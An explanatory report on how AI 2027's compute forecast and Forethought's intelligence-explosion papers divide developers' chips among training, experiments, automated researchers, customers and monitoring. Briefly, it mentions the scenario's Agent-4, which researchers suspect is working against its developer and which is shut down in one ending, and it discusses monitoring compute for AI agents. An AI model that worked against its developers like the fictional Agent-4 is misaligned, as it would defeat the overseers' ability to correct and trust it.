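# How Intelligence-Explosion Scenarios Divide Developers' Compute Among Research, Experiments and Deployment

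## What a compute budget is and why the scenarios need one

A compute budget is how an AI developer divides its chips among different jobs. "Compute" means both the chips a company can use and the calculations they perform. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their rivals use broadly the same chips to train new models, test research ideas, answer customers' requests and, increasingly, run AI systems that help build the next model. A chip used for one of these jobs can't be used for another at the same time, and companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips.

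How a developer divides its compute matters a great deal to forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then speeds up sharply. Anyone who writes such a forecast has to assume, explicitly or not, how many chips run the AI researchers, how many run their experiments and how many continue to serve customers. AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario about a fictional leading developer called OpenBrain, includes an explicit budget. In the scenario's supplement on chips, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) gives a percentage for each use from 2024 to the end of 2027, and he calls that part of his work "a best guess not an informed forecast".

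### What the chips do

AI developers use computing for more than training and inference (running a trained model to produce output), the two categories that public discussion usually covers.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from the internet word by word, which can occupy a large data centre for months. Dean guesses that OpenAI's main pre-training run in 2024 used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for four months. Post-training then turns the text predictor into a useful assistant. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Dean expected post-training to use most of the training compute from 2026.

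Some training data is synthetic. Developers generate it by running existing models, then grade and filter the output, discarding most of it. In Dean's illustration for 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o produces roughly 16 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each one good enough to keep.

Experiment compute goes to tests of research ideas, which developers often call "derisking runs". Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, separates these tests from the final training run, which produces the released version of a model. When people talk about the cost of training a model, they usually mean only the final run and leave out most of the research spending. Denain and Wu's central estimates, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), put final runs at less than a quarter of research spending at each of three developers.

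AI 2027 uses "research automation" to mean running AI systems that do the work of AI researchers. It hardly existed in 2024, when Dean supposes that OpenAI gave it about 1,000 H100s. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices. People still directed these agents, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This compute therefore currently runs assistants rather than the autonomous researchers in the scenarios.

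External deployment means running models for customers outside the company, through chatbots, coding tools and direct access for other firms' software.

Monitoring is the smallest line in Dean's budget. He assumes that a monitoring model that takes a tenth as much compute to run reads about half of all the text, so he adds the shares of external deployment and research automation and divides by 20. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in the summer of 2026 after a security incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, four times Dean's 5%. That figure comes from heavy checks on the company's most capable models, mostly in training and evaluation runs with tools, and ordinary customer traffic may need much less.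 It may be a better guide than Dean's figure for automated researchers, which would use tools all day.

The budget lines overlap. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, and synthetic data generation is also inference, so a company's inference total does not show how much compute it uses to serve customers. An automated researcher also uses compute from two lines at once, because some chips generate its reasoning and code while others run its experiments.

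### Why automated research forces a choice

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what happens if AI systems can do every task in AI research and the stock of chips then stops growing. They call such systems ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. These systems might find a better training method or a more efficient model design, which would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and these would find the next improvement. If each cycle is faster than the last, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate while the stock of chips stays fixed. Diminishing returns work against this acceleration, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

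A toy model in the paper illustrates the balance. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the pattern continues, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the time between doublings shrinks towards zero eight months from the start. If the second doubling takes six papers instead, the two researchers need three months, the next doubling takes four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. Progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice the research effort of the one before.

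This toy model implicitly assumes a compute budget in which every chip runs AI researchers and none trains models, tests ideas or earns money. Eth and Davidson discuss experiments and training time separately, as the two main obstacles to an explosion, and their treatment of experiments shows how much this assumption matters. They measure the strength of the loop by the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Above 1, progress explodes, and below 1, it fizzles. Their best guess from the history of AI software is about 1 to 4. But computing power was growing fast during that period, which let researchers run more and larger experiments. Once they allow for a fixed stock of chips, their guess falls to about 0.5 to 2, part of which is below 1.

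The automated workforces in these scenarios are so large because chips that trained a model can run it afterwards. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that enough computing power to train a leading model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected many millions of copies within a few years. But the workforce lasts only while the chips keep running those copies. If the company returns the chips to training, it gets the next model sooner but does less research in the meantime. If it uses them for experiments, it has fewer automated researchers, but each gets more results. Dean holds research automation at 6% throughout 2027 because a higher share would leave the company with plenty of research labour and too little compute for experiments. Chips that serve customers do no research, though the customers' fees help pay for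 the rest.

An episode at OpenAI offers some evidence of how easily chips can move from one job to another. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted where its staff could run Astra, a model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers had found other uses for most of the chips within days. But they moved the chips from one kind of research to another, and a company might find it much harder to take chips away from paying customers.

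### Chips, calculations and money

Forecasters measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same processing power. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second on 16-bit numbers, where each operation is an addition or a multiplication. Nvidia's later B200 can perform about 2.5 times as many, so it counts as about 2.5 H100e. Researchers state the size of a training run as its total FLOP, which is the work the chips do over the length of the run.

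Utilisation connects the two. It is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a job achieves, and it falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data, for each other and for the next job. The conversion is

FLOP = H100e × 10¹⁵ per second × seconds × utilisation.

Dean's figures for 2026 illustrate the formula. He puts the leading company's average compute for the year at 4 million H100e, at a cost of $30 billion, with 30% utilisation. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the formula yields 3.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which he rounds to 4 × 10²⁸. He assigns 4% of the compute to research automation, which is 160,000 H100e. The right-hand column below is this report's calculation from his inputs.

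| Measure | Whole company, 2026 | Research automation at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4 million H100e | 160,000 H100e |
| Money | $30 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Calculations, with every job at 30% utilisation | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Calculations, with research automation at 10% | about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The chip count is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which totaled around 20 million H100e. That is 2 to 3 million H100e, between Dean's averages of 1 million for 2025 and 4 million for 2026.

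The last row of the table shows that a job's share of the chips can differ from its share of the calculations. Dean assumes 10% utilisation when OpenAI serves customers, because requests arrive irregularly and are hard to process together. If automated researchers ran at the same 10%, they would occupy 4% of the chips and perform little more than 1% of the calculations. Dean uses 35% for pre-training and 20% for post-training. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training and, for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. Experiments also waste capacity through failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs, so a company could spend the same sum on experiments as on a final training run and get fewer calculations.

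Low utilisation raises the price of each calculation. Denain and Wu convert FLOP to dollars by multiplying the chip-hours a job needs by the hourly rent. At the chip speed they use and a rent of $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million at 30% utilisation and about $560 million at 10% (calculated here).

Inference runs at low utilisation largely because of memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its processor. While a model reads a prompt, the chips process all the tokens together and spend most of the time on arithmetic. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must again fetch its weights, the numbers it learned in training, along with stored data about the conversation so far. The arithmetic units are mostly idle while they wait for this data.

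A developer can share each fetch of the model's weights among many requests by answering them at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. If prompts are 8,000 tokens and answers 1,000, and the rack reads new prompts while writing earlier answers, memory bandwidth is the limit up to about 870 simultaneous requests, and arithmetic speed is the limit beyond that. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the switch comes at 130 requests. These figures are ideal. When Epoch fitted its calculation to 111 real test runs, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated bandwidth, so in practice memory remains the limit up to a larger number of requests.

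AI agents also vary substantially in how much arithmetic they need for each unit of bandwidth, depending on the task and the model's design, according to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026). Using a single rate to convert H100e into working AI researchers is therefore a simplification, and Dean stops using one when he estimates how many copies the company can run. For the first quarter of 2027, the 6% he allocates to research automation equals about 400,000 H100e by processing power but 800,000 H100s by memory bandwidth, because he expects the company to have designed an inference chip with twice the H100's bandwidth relative to its processing power. The two measures have already diverged in reality. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times.

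Shares of spending can differ from shares of chips because the cost of an H100e varies. Dean's totals imply that a year's use of one H100e costs about $21,600 in 2024 and $7,500 in 2026 (calculated here), so a company that kept its older chips for experiments and served customers on new ones would report one split in dollars and another in H100e. His dollar figures are also imprecise, with $30 billion for 2026 in the table of compute use and $40 billion in the table of company finances. OpenAI's $600 a day per researcher is a customer price, which may differ from what the chips cost the company. Many developers also rent much of their compute, so the counts in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cover the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them.

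### Four views of the split

In AI 2027, the leading company shifts compute from customers to experiments, which take 35% of its compute by the end of 2027, against 13% for external deployment. Forethought's researchers give no budget. They assume a fixed pool of chips for experiments and argue that abundant AI labour could make far better use of it. Some critics expect a shortage of compute for experiments to hold back the acceleration, since another million AI researchers would add little if they all had to wait for chips to test their ideas. Others expect paying customers to keep a large share of compute, because their fees finance the chips and a developer that neglects them may lose them to a rival.

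Much of the disagreement is about how much compute developers actually use for each job, which outsiders can only partly see. The exact percentages matter little to the scenarios if changing them barely changes the predicted speed of progress. Another question is how much compute any plausible split would leave for work that nobody lists, such as using AI systems for forecasting and policy analysis during the acceleration.

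## AI 2027: compute moves from customers to experiments

Dean's budget runs from OpenAI's chips in 2024 to OpenBrain's in the last quarter of 2027, by which time OpenBrain has automated its research. Each column below shows the average number of chips the company uses during the period and the percentage that goes to each job. The final column covers the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing even though its researchers suspect their best model is working against them.

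| | 2024 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute (H100e) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data generation | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Research automation | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
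| External deployment | 33% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

The compute split hardly changes until 2027. Then the shares for customers and training runs both fall quickly, and by the end of the year each is 20 percentage points lower than in 2024. Experiments gain 31 of those 40 points, research automation gains 5, and synthetic data and monitoring gain 2 each.

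The leading company's total compute grows 60-fold over the same period, so a falling share can still mean many more chips. Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips to rise from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 100 million at the end of 2027, and the leading company's share of that stock to rise from about 5% to as much as 20%. This report calculates the number of chips for each job by multiplying Dean's share for that job by his total for the company.

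| H100e | 2024 | 2026 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 | Growth, 2024 to Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 100,000 | 1.6 million | 2.64 million | 3 million | 30 times |
| Synthetic data generation | 50,000 | 800,000 | 2.64 million | 3.3 million | 66 times |
| Research experiments | 10,000 | 240,000 | 3.36 million | 5.25 million | 525 times |
| Research automation | 2,500 | 160,000 | 720,000 | 900,000 | 360 times |
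| External deployment | 82,500 | 1.12 million | 2.16 million | 1.95 million | 24 times |
| Monitoring | 5,000 | 80,000 | 360,000 | 600,000 | 120 times |

Customers end up with 24 times as many chips as in 2024, an increase that Dean considers roughly in line with his revenue forecast. Their allocation shrinks only once, in the last quarter of 2027, when about 210,000 H100e move to other work. Until then, OpenBrain gets the compute for its experiments mostly by giving customers a smaller share of each new batch of chips.

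### The reasons for each share

Dean guesses that OpenAI spent 40% of its 2024 compute on training runs, with about 60% of that on pre-training and the rest on reinforcement learning. The runs he describes account for only about half of the 40%. By this report's calculation, the four-month pre-training run and two and a half months of reinforcement learning on the same number of chips average about 54,000 H100s over the year, while a 40% share implies 100,000. He doesn't say how the other 46,000 were used.

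He expects no large pre-training runs in 2027. OpenBrain instead uses reinforcement learning to keep improving Agent-2, the large model it trained in 2026. He expects training compute to stay about constant, partly because the company doesn't want to copy the model's weights to more data centres, where someone might steal them. (In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027.) New chips therefore go to research, and training's share falls. His table does show training compute growing, from 2.1 million H100e in the first quarter to 3 million in the last, but the company's total compute more than doubles in that time.

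Compute for synthetic data follows compute for post-training, which uses the data. Dean assumes that in 2024 OpenAI used GPT-4o and a larger unreleased model, Orion, to produce about 35 trillion tokens of good training data for its reasoning models. He writes that he expects synthetic data's share of compute to grow to about 30% in 2027, but in his table it peaks at 27% in the first quarter and then drops to 22% as experiments expand. AI 2027 describes three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies producing training data day and night in March 2027, during this peak, while another two update the model's weights.

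The estimate for customers has the best public evidence. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Dean supposes that this roughly tripled by the middle of the year, to 400 billion tokens a day, then quadrupled once OpenAI released its first reasoning models. That averages about a trillion tokens a day, and he adds another trillion for the prompts that the models read. He calculates that 75,000 H100s, or 30% of OpenAI's chips, could handle this traffic at 10% utilisation, which is close to the 33% in the table.

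He expects the customers' share to fall because internal work becomes more valuable and the company delays releasing its best models, since they speed up its own research. He adds in a footnote that a company might sell some sensitive capabilities, such as AI agents for cyber defence, to a few institutions that will pay a high price for early access. This would bring in money without using many chips.

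OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in January 2027, officially because the model is dangerous but also because the company wants to concentrate on AI research. It doesn't release a model of the new generation until July, when it sells Agent-3-mini, a smaller version of its internal Agent-3 that costs a tenth as much to run. AI 2027 explains in its footnotes that OpenBrain designed the model to run efficiently so that it wouldn't hold up internal work. Customers could therefore get far more out of each chip in late 2027 than in 2026, so the drop from 28% to 13% in their share of compute may exaggerate how much service they lose.

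Compute for experiments grows because there are more researchers with ideas to test. Dean estimates that OpenAI's experiments used an average of 10,000 H100s in 2024, or about 10²⁶ FLOP over the year. He expects experiment compute to become an increasingly important bottleneck as AI systems take over the other parts of research. The four quarterly budgets for 2027 add up to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP of experiments (calculated here), 1.5 times what he allows for training Agent-2.

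### Why running researchers stops at 6%

Dean gives the least reasoning for research automation, although the scenario depends on it most. He checks his 2024 figure of 1,000 H100s by supposing that OpenAI had 1,000 employees. Each would get around 16 minutes of model output a day, which seems reasonable to him. The share of compute for research automation then rises to 6% as OpenBrain starts to automate its research with expensive models.

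He stops at 6% to leave enough compute for experiments, but his own figures suggest experiment compute is already scarce. In 2024 OpenAI had 10,000 H100s for experiments and, on his assumption, 1,000 employees, or ten chips each. At the start of 2027 OpenBrain has about 980,000 H100e for experiments and 300,000 copies of its AI researcher, or a little over three chips each. Each copy also thinks about 23 times as fast as a person, using the scenario's yardstick of ten words a second for human thought. Per hour of human-speed thinking, an AI researcher therefore has about a seventieth of the experiment compute that an OpenAI employee had in 2024 (calculated here). The real drop would be steeper, because not all of those employees ran experiments.

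Even with the experiment share raised to 35%, experiment compute for each hour of human-speed thinking is only about 40% higher in the last quarter of 2027 than at the start of the year (calculated here). By then there are almost nine chips for each copy, but the copies think 43 times as fast as a person.

In AI 2027, this shortage limits research speed. In March 2027, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match the output of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. AI 2027 attributes this to bottlenecks and the diminishing value of extra programming. In June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies and 25% for experiments, and progress is ten times as fast. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast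 as a human. They are equivalent to 15 million researchers at human speed, but progress is only about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI. By then OpenBrain is badly short of chips for experiments.

This is a good argument for a low share, but not for 6% specifically, and Dean gives no calculation for the number. If OpenBrain took another 6 percentage points from experiments, it could run twice as many researchers. That would cut its experiment compute by 43% in the first quarter of 2027, which looks like a bad trade, but by only 17% in the last quarter. Whether OpenBrain should make that trade depends on how much extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

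### From 6% of the chips to 300,000 copies

Dean's calculation starts from the 400,000 H100e that OpenBrain gives to research automation in early 2027, which he counts as 800,000 H100s by memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is double because OpenBrain uses its own inference chip, which has 60 times the silicon of an H100 and costs about $600,000. Each chip has the processing power of 100 H100s and the bandwidth of 200 (720 terabytes a second), so the 400,000 H100e amount to 4,000 chips. With Nvidia's 2027 chips, as Dean projects them, the same processing power would come with only about 350,000 H100s' worth of bandwidth (calculated here).

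To estimate the model's size, he assumes Agent-2 is trained on 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 1,000 times as much as GPT-4. He starts from an estimate that GPT-4o uses 200 billion weights for each token, and assumes that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. This gives about 6 trillion weights, but he uses 10 trillion, which take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each.

Memory limits how many copies of the model a chip can run at once. Each chip holds 17.8 terabytes. The model's weights take up 5 terabytes and Dean sets aside 1.8 for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for the data the model stores about each conversation. He assumes that each copy is working with 20,000 tokens of text, which requires 25 gigabytes of stored data for a model of the size he has in mind, so one chip has room for 440 copies.

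The copies on a chip share each read of the weights, but the chip has to read each copy's stored conversation separately. To write one more token for each of its 440 copies, a chip must read 5 terabytes of weights and 11 terabytes of conversations, 16 in total. At 720 terabytes a second, it can do this 45 times a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

OpenBrain can get more speed by running fewer copies and by spreading one set of weights over several chips, which then read it together. The general rule behind Dean's examples is

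tokens per second = (chips in the group × 720) ÷ (5 + 0.025 × copies in the group),

where the top line is the group's bandwidth in terabytes a second and the bottom line is the number of terabytes it reads for each token. Dean works out two extreme cases. In the fast one, ten chips share a set of weights and serve only ten copies, each of which writes about 1,350 tokens a second.

| | Chips in a group | Copies in a group | Data read for each token | Speed of each copy | Copies on 4,000 chips |
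|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as possible | 1 | 440 | 16 TB | 45 tokens a second | 1.76 million |
| Forecast for Q1 2027 | 4 | 300 | 12.5 TB | 230 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| As fast as possible | 10 | 10 | 5.3 TB | 1,350 tokens a second | 4,000 |

For the forecast, Dean assumes that OpenBrain values the number of copies and their speed about equally, and he reads 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second off a curve between the extremes. He doesn't show how he calculated this point. This report's reconstruction, in the middle row of the table, matches his numbers almost exactly if four chips share each set of weights and serve 300 copies.

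The calculation assumes the chips reach their full rated bandwidth. If they reached only about 30% of it, as in Epoch AI's test runs, the 300,000 researchers would each write about 70 tokens a second and think about seven times as fast as a person (calculated here). Dean also says he didn't fully account for delays in passing data between chips.

Arithmetic could also be a limit, but Dean doesn't check this. With 10 trillion weights, each token takes about 20 trillion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. The whole workforce would need about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, while 400,000 H100e can do 4 × 10²⁰ at 16-bit precision. Even if the chips did four-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit, they would have to reach 86% of their rated speed, compared with the 65% in Epoch AI's tests. But Dean rounded the model up from about 6 trillion weights, and at that size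 they would need only about 55% (calculated here). The forecast is therefore just about feasible on arithmetic but optimistic on bandwidth.

By the end of 2027 the 6% comes to 10,000 chips. Dean expects better algorithms to have shrunk the best model to 2 trillion weights by then, even though it's far more intelligent, so the company can run more copies at higher speed. Throughout the year, the scenario shows fewer copies running than his table does.

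| | Dean's table | AI 2027's text |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | 300,000 copies, 230 tokens a second | March: 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed |
| Mid-2027 | 400,000 copies, 290 tokens a second | June: 250,000 copies |
| Third quarter | 500,000 copies, 360 tokens a second | September: 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed |
| Fourth quarter | 600,000 copies, 430 tokens a second | |

These differences aren't serious, because the scenario's smaller, faster workforce produces within about 20% of Dean's total output in both March and September (calculated here, counting a token as a word, as Dean does in his comparisons with human thinking speed). The summary at the top of Dean's forecast is harder to reconcile. There he expects about a million copies at 500 words a second by the end of 2027, also on 6% of the compute, which is nearly twice the output in his table.

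According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, each of the scenario's superhuman programmers uses about eight copies of Agent-3, so a copy doesn't equal a researcher. By that ratio, 200,000 copies would make 25,000 programmers, but the main text has 50,000.

### Alignment and monitoring

Dean states the compute for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, as a percentage of internal workloads. These are synthetic data, experiments and research automation. In the last quarter of 2027, they take 63% of the company's compute, and alignment gets 3% of that. Alignment's share of all the company's compute is therefore about 1.9% (0.63 × 0.03, calculated here), or around 280,000 H100e.

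In 2024 alignment's share of internal workloads was higher, at 5%, but internal workloads used only 25% of the company's chips, so alignment had about 1.25% of all compute, or some 3,000 H100e. Over the three years, alignment's share of internal workloads falls, but its share of the company's total compute rises by about half and its chips increase 90-fold (calculated here). Dean doesn't say how he chose the 5% or the 3%, or how the alignment researchers divide their compute between experiments and AI assistants.

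In 2024 and 2026, the monitoring share follows Dean's rule, which sets it at a twentieth of external deployment and research automation combined. In 2027 it is higher than the rule gives. For the last quarter, the rule gives (13 + 6) ÷ 20, or about 1%, but the table has 4%. For the other quarters, the rule gives a little over 1%, but the table has 3%.

He may have widened the rule for 2027. If monitors also read the output of experiments and synthetic data generation, the same division gives 3.3% to 3.8% in every quarter, which is close to the table (calculated here). He mentions that monitoring might spread to more internal uses in later years. The larger number may also be more realistic, since OpenAI's reported overhead of about 20%, applied to the customer and research automation lines, would be 3.8% of OpenBrain's chips. The difference is significant because 3 percentage points in late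 2027 is 450,000 H100e, half of what the company uses to run all its AI researchers.

### What the slowdown ending changes

In October 2027, a committee of company managers and government officials votes on whether OpenBrain should slow down in response to the evidence against Agent-4. Dean's table covers only the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing. In a footnote that seems to belong to the alignment row, he writes that the share "spikes" in the slowdown ending, but he gives no figure.

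In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, increasing its total expertise fivefold, and shuts down Agent-4. It spends October training Safer-1, a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By January 2028, hundreds more alignment researchers have joined. The scenario gives no new compute percentages for these changes. If alignment compute grew fivefold along with the number of experts, it would rise from 1.9% to about 9% of the company's total (calculated here), but this is only an illustration.

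The biggest change is in OpenBrain's total compute. In November the president uses emergency powers to close the advanced AI projects of its five main American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. With Dean's global total of 100 million H100e, this would be 50 million, more than three times the average in the last column of his table. Each use would then get much more compute even if its percentage stayed the same, and an unchanged 6% for research automation would be 3 million H100e.

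OpenBrain doesn't seem to use its new chips this way. In April 2028 it has almost half a million superhuman researchers working at 40 times human speed, slightly fewer and slower than the 600,000 in Dean's table for the end of 2027. Either each copy of the new model needs much more compute, or OpenBrain is spending a much smaller share on running researchers. The scenario doesn't specify which, or what share of the larger pool goes to customers, although OpenBrain releases a smaller version of its superhuman model to the public in May.

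### How firm the figures are

Dean rates his confidence in each part of his forecast. He calls his projections of how many chips the world will make, and who will use them, "uncertain but informed". He rates the usage shares lower, as an exploratory best guess. The calculation of copies and speed gets the same label as the chip projections, but it starts from the 6% usage share, so the number of AI researchers is no more certain than that guess. He also warns that everything after the first two parts depends heavily on the fast progress that the scenario assumes.

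The AI 2027 team relies on the forecast for two of the scenario's main claims, according to AI 2027's *Research*, the index to the supplements. The claims are that companies will train models with 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, and that by 2027 they will have hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants working internally. The first requires a large share of compute to go to training runs through 2026. It seems more likely than the second, which depends on the compute allocated to research automation, the special inference chip and a good deal of luck with bandwidth.

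Dean's summary and table also disagree about the share of compute that goes to customers at the end of 2027. The summary gives external deployment and training runs about 20% each, while the table gives training runs 20% and external deployment 13%. The 20% for external deployment would fit the first quarter of the year, and the 2027 average, weighted by the number of chips in each quarter, is about 17% (calculated here). In the last quarter, the difference between 13% and 20% is about a million H100e, more than the whole allocation to research automation. Citations of AI 2027's customer share are therefore ambiguous unless they specify which figure they use.

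The AI 2027 team has since revised its dates, but the updates it noted on the scenario in 2025 did not change the compute shares. In July it noted that updates to its model had pushed back its median date for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half. In November it explained that 2027 had been its most likely single year for human-level AI, while its median estimates were somewhat later. If automated research arrives later, the shift of compute from customers to experiments presumably does too, when the company has more chips and the shift would affect more customers.

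*Europe 2031*, a later scenario about Europe's place in AI, draws heavily on the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, for its forecast of growth in the world's AI compute. It lowers the group's earlier estimate of 435 gigawatts by 2030 to around 370 gigawatts by 2031, because a shortage of the machines that print advanced chips will probably slow production. The AI Futures Project's forthcoming work also assumes slower growth. *Europe 2031* assigns a little under 70% of the compute to the United States and about 5% to Europe. It doesn't divide any company's compute among training, experiments and customers, so it doesn't use Dean's shares.

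## Forethought: a fixed pool for experiments and no printed budget

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), from Forethought, starts roughly where Dean's budget ends, with a developer whose AI systems already do all of its research. The paper simulates software progress from that point using two inputs, the thinking those AI systems do and the compute for their experiments. The thinking grows as the software improves, while experiment compute stays constant. The paper gives no percentages, but the weights on the two inputs in its equations imply how a developer should divide its chips between them, although Forethought doesn't draw that conclusion.

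The paper defines ASARA as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies the thinking that goes into research by 900. Davidson and Houlden consider ASARA weaker than AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human in the field, and closer to AI 2027's superhuman programmer.

### The equations

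The model comes from the economics of innovation, where progress depends on research effort and new ideas become harder to find:

Rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)

L = d × S

| Symbol | Meaning | Median value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Level of AI software | grows |
| L | Cognitive labour, the thinking that AI researchers do | grows in step with S |
| C | Compute for experiments | constant |
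| R | Research input, which combines L and C | |
| α | Weight of labour relative to experiment compute | 0.5 |
| λ | Parallel-work exponent; below 1, doubling the research input less than doubles progress | 0.6 |
| β | How quickly improvements become harder to find | 0.25 |
| a, b, c, d | Constants that set the speed at the start | |

Software "doubles" when an improvement to it helps as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. The improvement may make copies use less compute, run faster or be more capable.

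At the median values, the loop is finely balanced, with each doubling of software taking about 3% less time than the one before (calculated here). When software doubles, so does labour, which raises the research input by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. The parallel-work exponent reduces this to a 23% faster pace, but the next improvement is also harder to find, which slows the pace by 16%.

Davidson and Houlden write the same balance as r = αλ ÷ β, which is 1.2 at the median. Eth and Davidson's earlier paper also uses r, with 1 as the tipping point, but its examples leave out the penalty for parallel work, so the pace changes much faster in them. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last in the earlier paper and 9% longer in the later one. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last in the earlier paper and 13% less in the later one. The later paper's percentages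 are calculated here.

The second equation contains the assumption that matters most for the compute budget. Labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a 10% increase in labour always raises the research input by about 5%, however little compute each researcher has. Enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Many economists and AI forecasters dispute this, and Forethought answers them in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

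### The speed-up when ASARA arrives

Davidson and Houlden use a slightly different version of the model to estimate how much faster progress becomes on the day a company deploys ASARA. In this version, the parallel-work exponent applies only to the number of researchers, because 30 researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work, while one researcher who thinks 30 times as fast doesn't.

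- Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), which is 2.8.
- Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, which is 5.5.
- The two effects together make software progress 15 times as fast.

The main equations apply the exponent to the whole research input, so 900 times the labour would give 900^0.3, or about 7.7 times (calculated here). Neither version sets aside chips to run the new workforce, since experiment compute is the same before and after.

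Other methods gave a wide range of estimates. Forethought directly asked five AI researchers how much ASARA would speed up overall AI progress, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, that implies a speed-up of about 10 times for software. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. The AI 2027 team had asked researchers how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down, and calculated from their answer of 40% that ASARA would speed up software progress 21 times.

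That 40% is also a rough check on the equations. The main version implies that a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow progress by 50%, and the version behind the 15-fold figure implies a 68% slowdown (calculated here). The researchers therefore seem to think they depend less on compute than Forethought assumes. But they were imagining a compute cut in their own jobs, and an automated workforce would have far less compute for each hour of thinking.

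Davidson and Houlden use a speed-up of 2 to 32 times in the simulation, with a median of 8. This is lower than most of their estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have found some of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives.

### From 1.4 to 1.2: the returns to research

Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of r from Epoch AI's data on image recognition, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments.

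| Adjustment | Value of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing, so there are no new scales at which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find before ASARA arrives | 1.2 |

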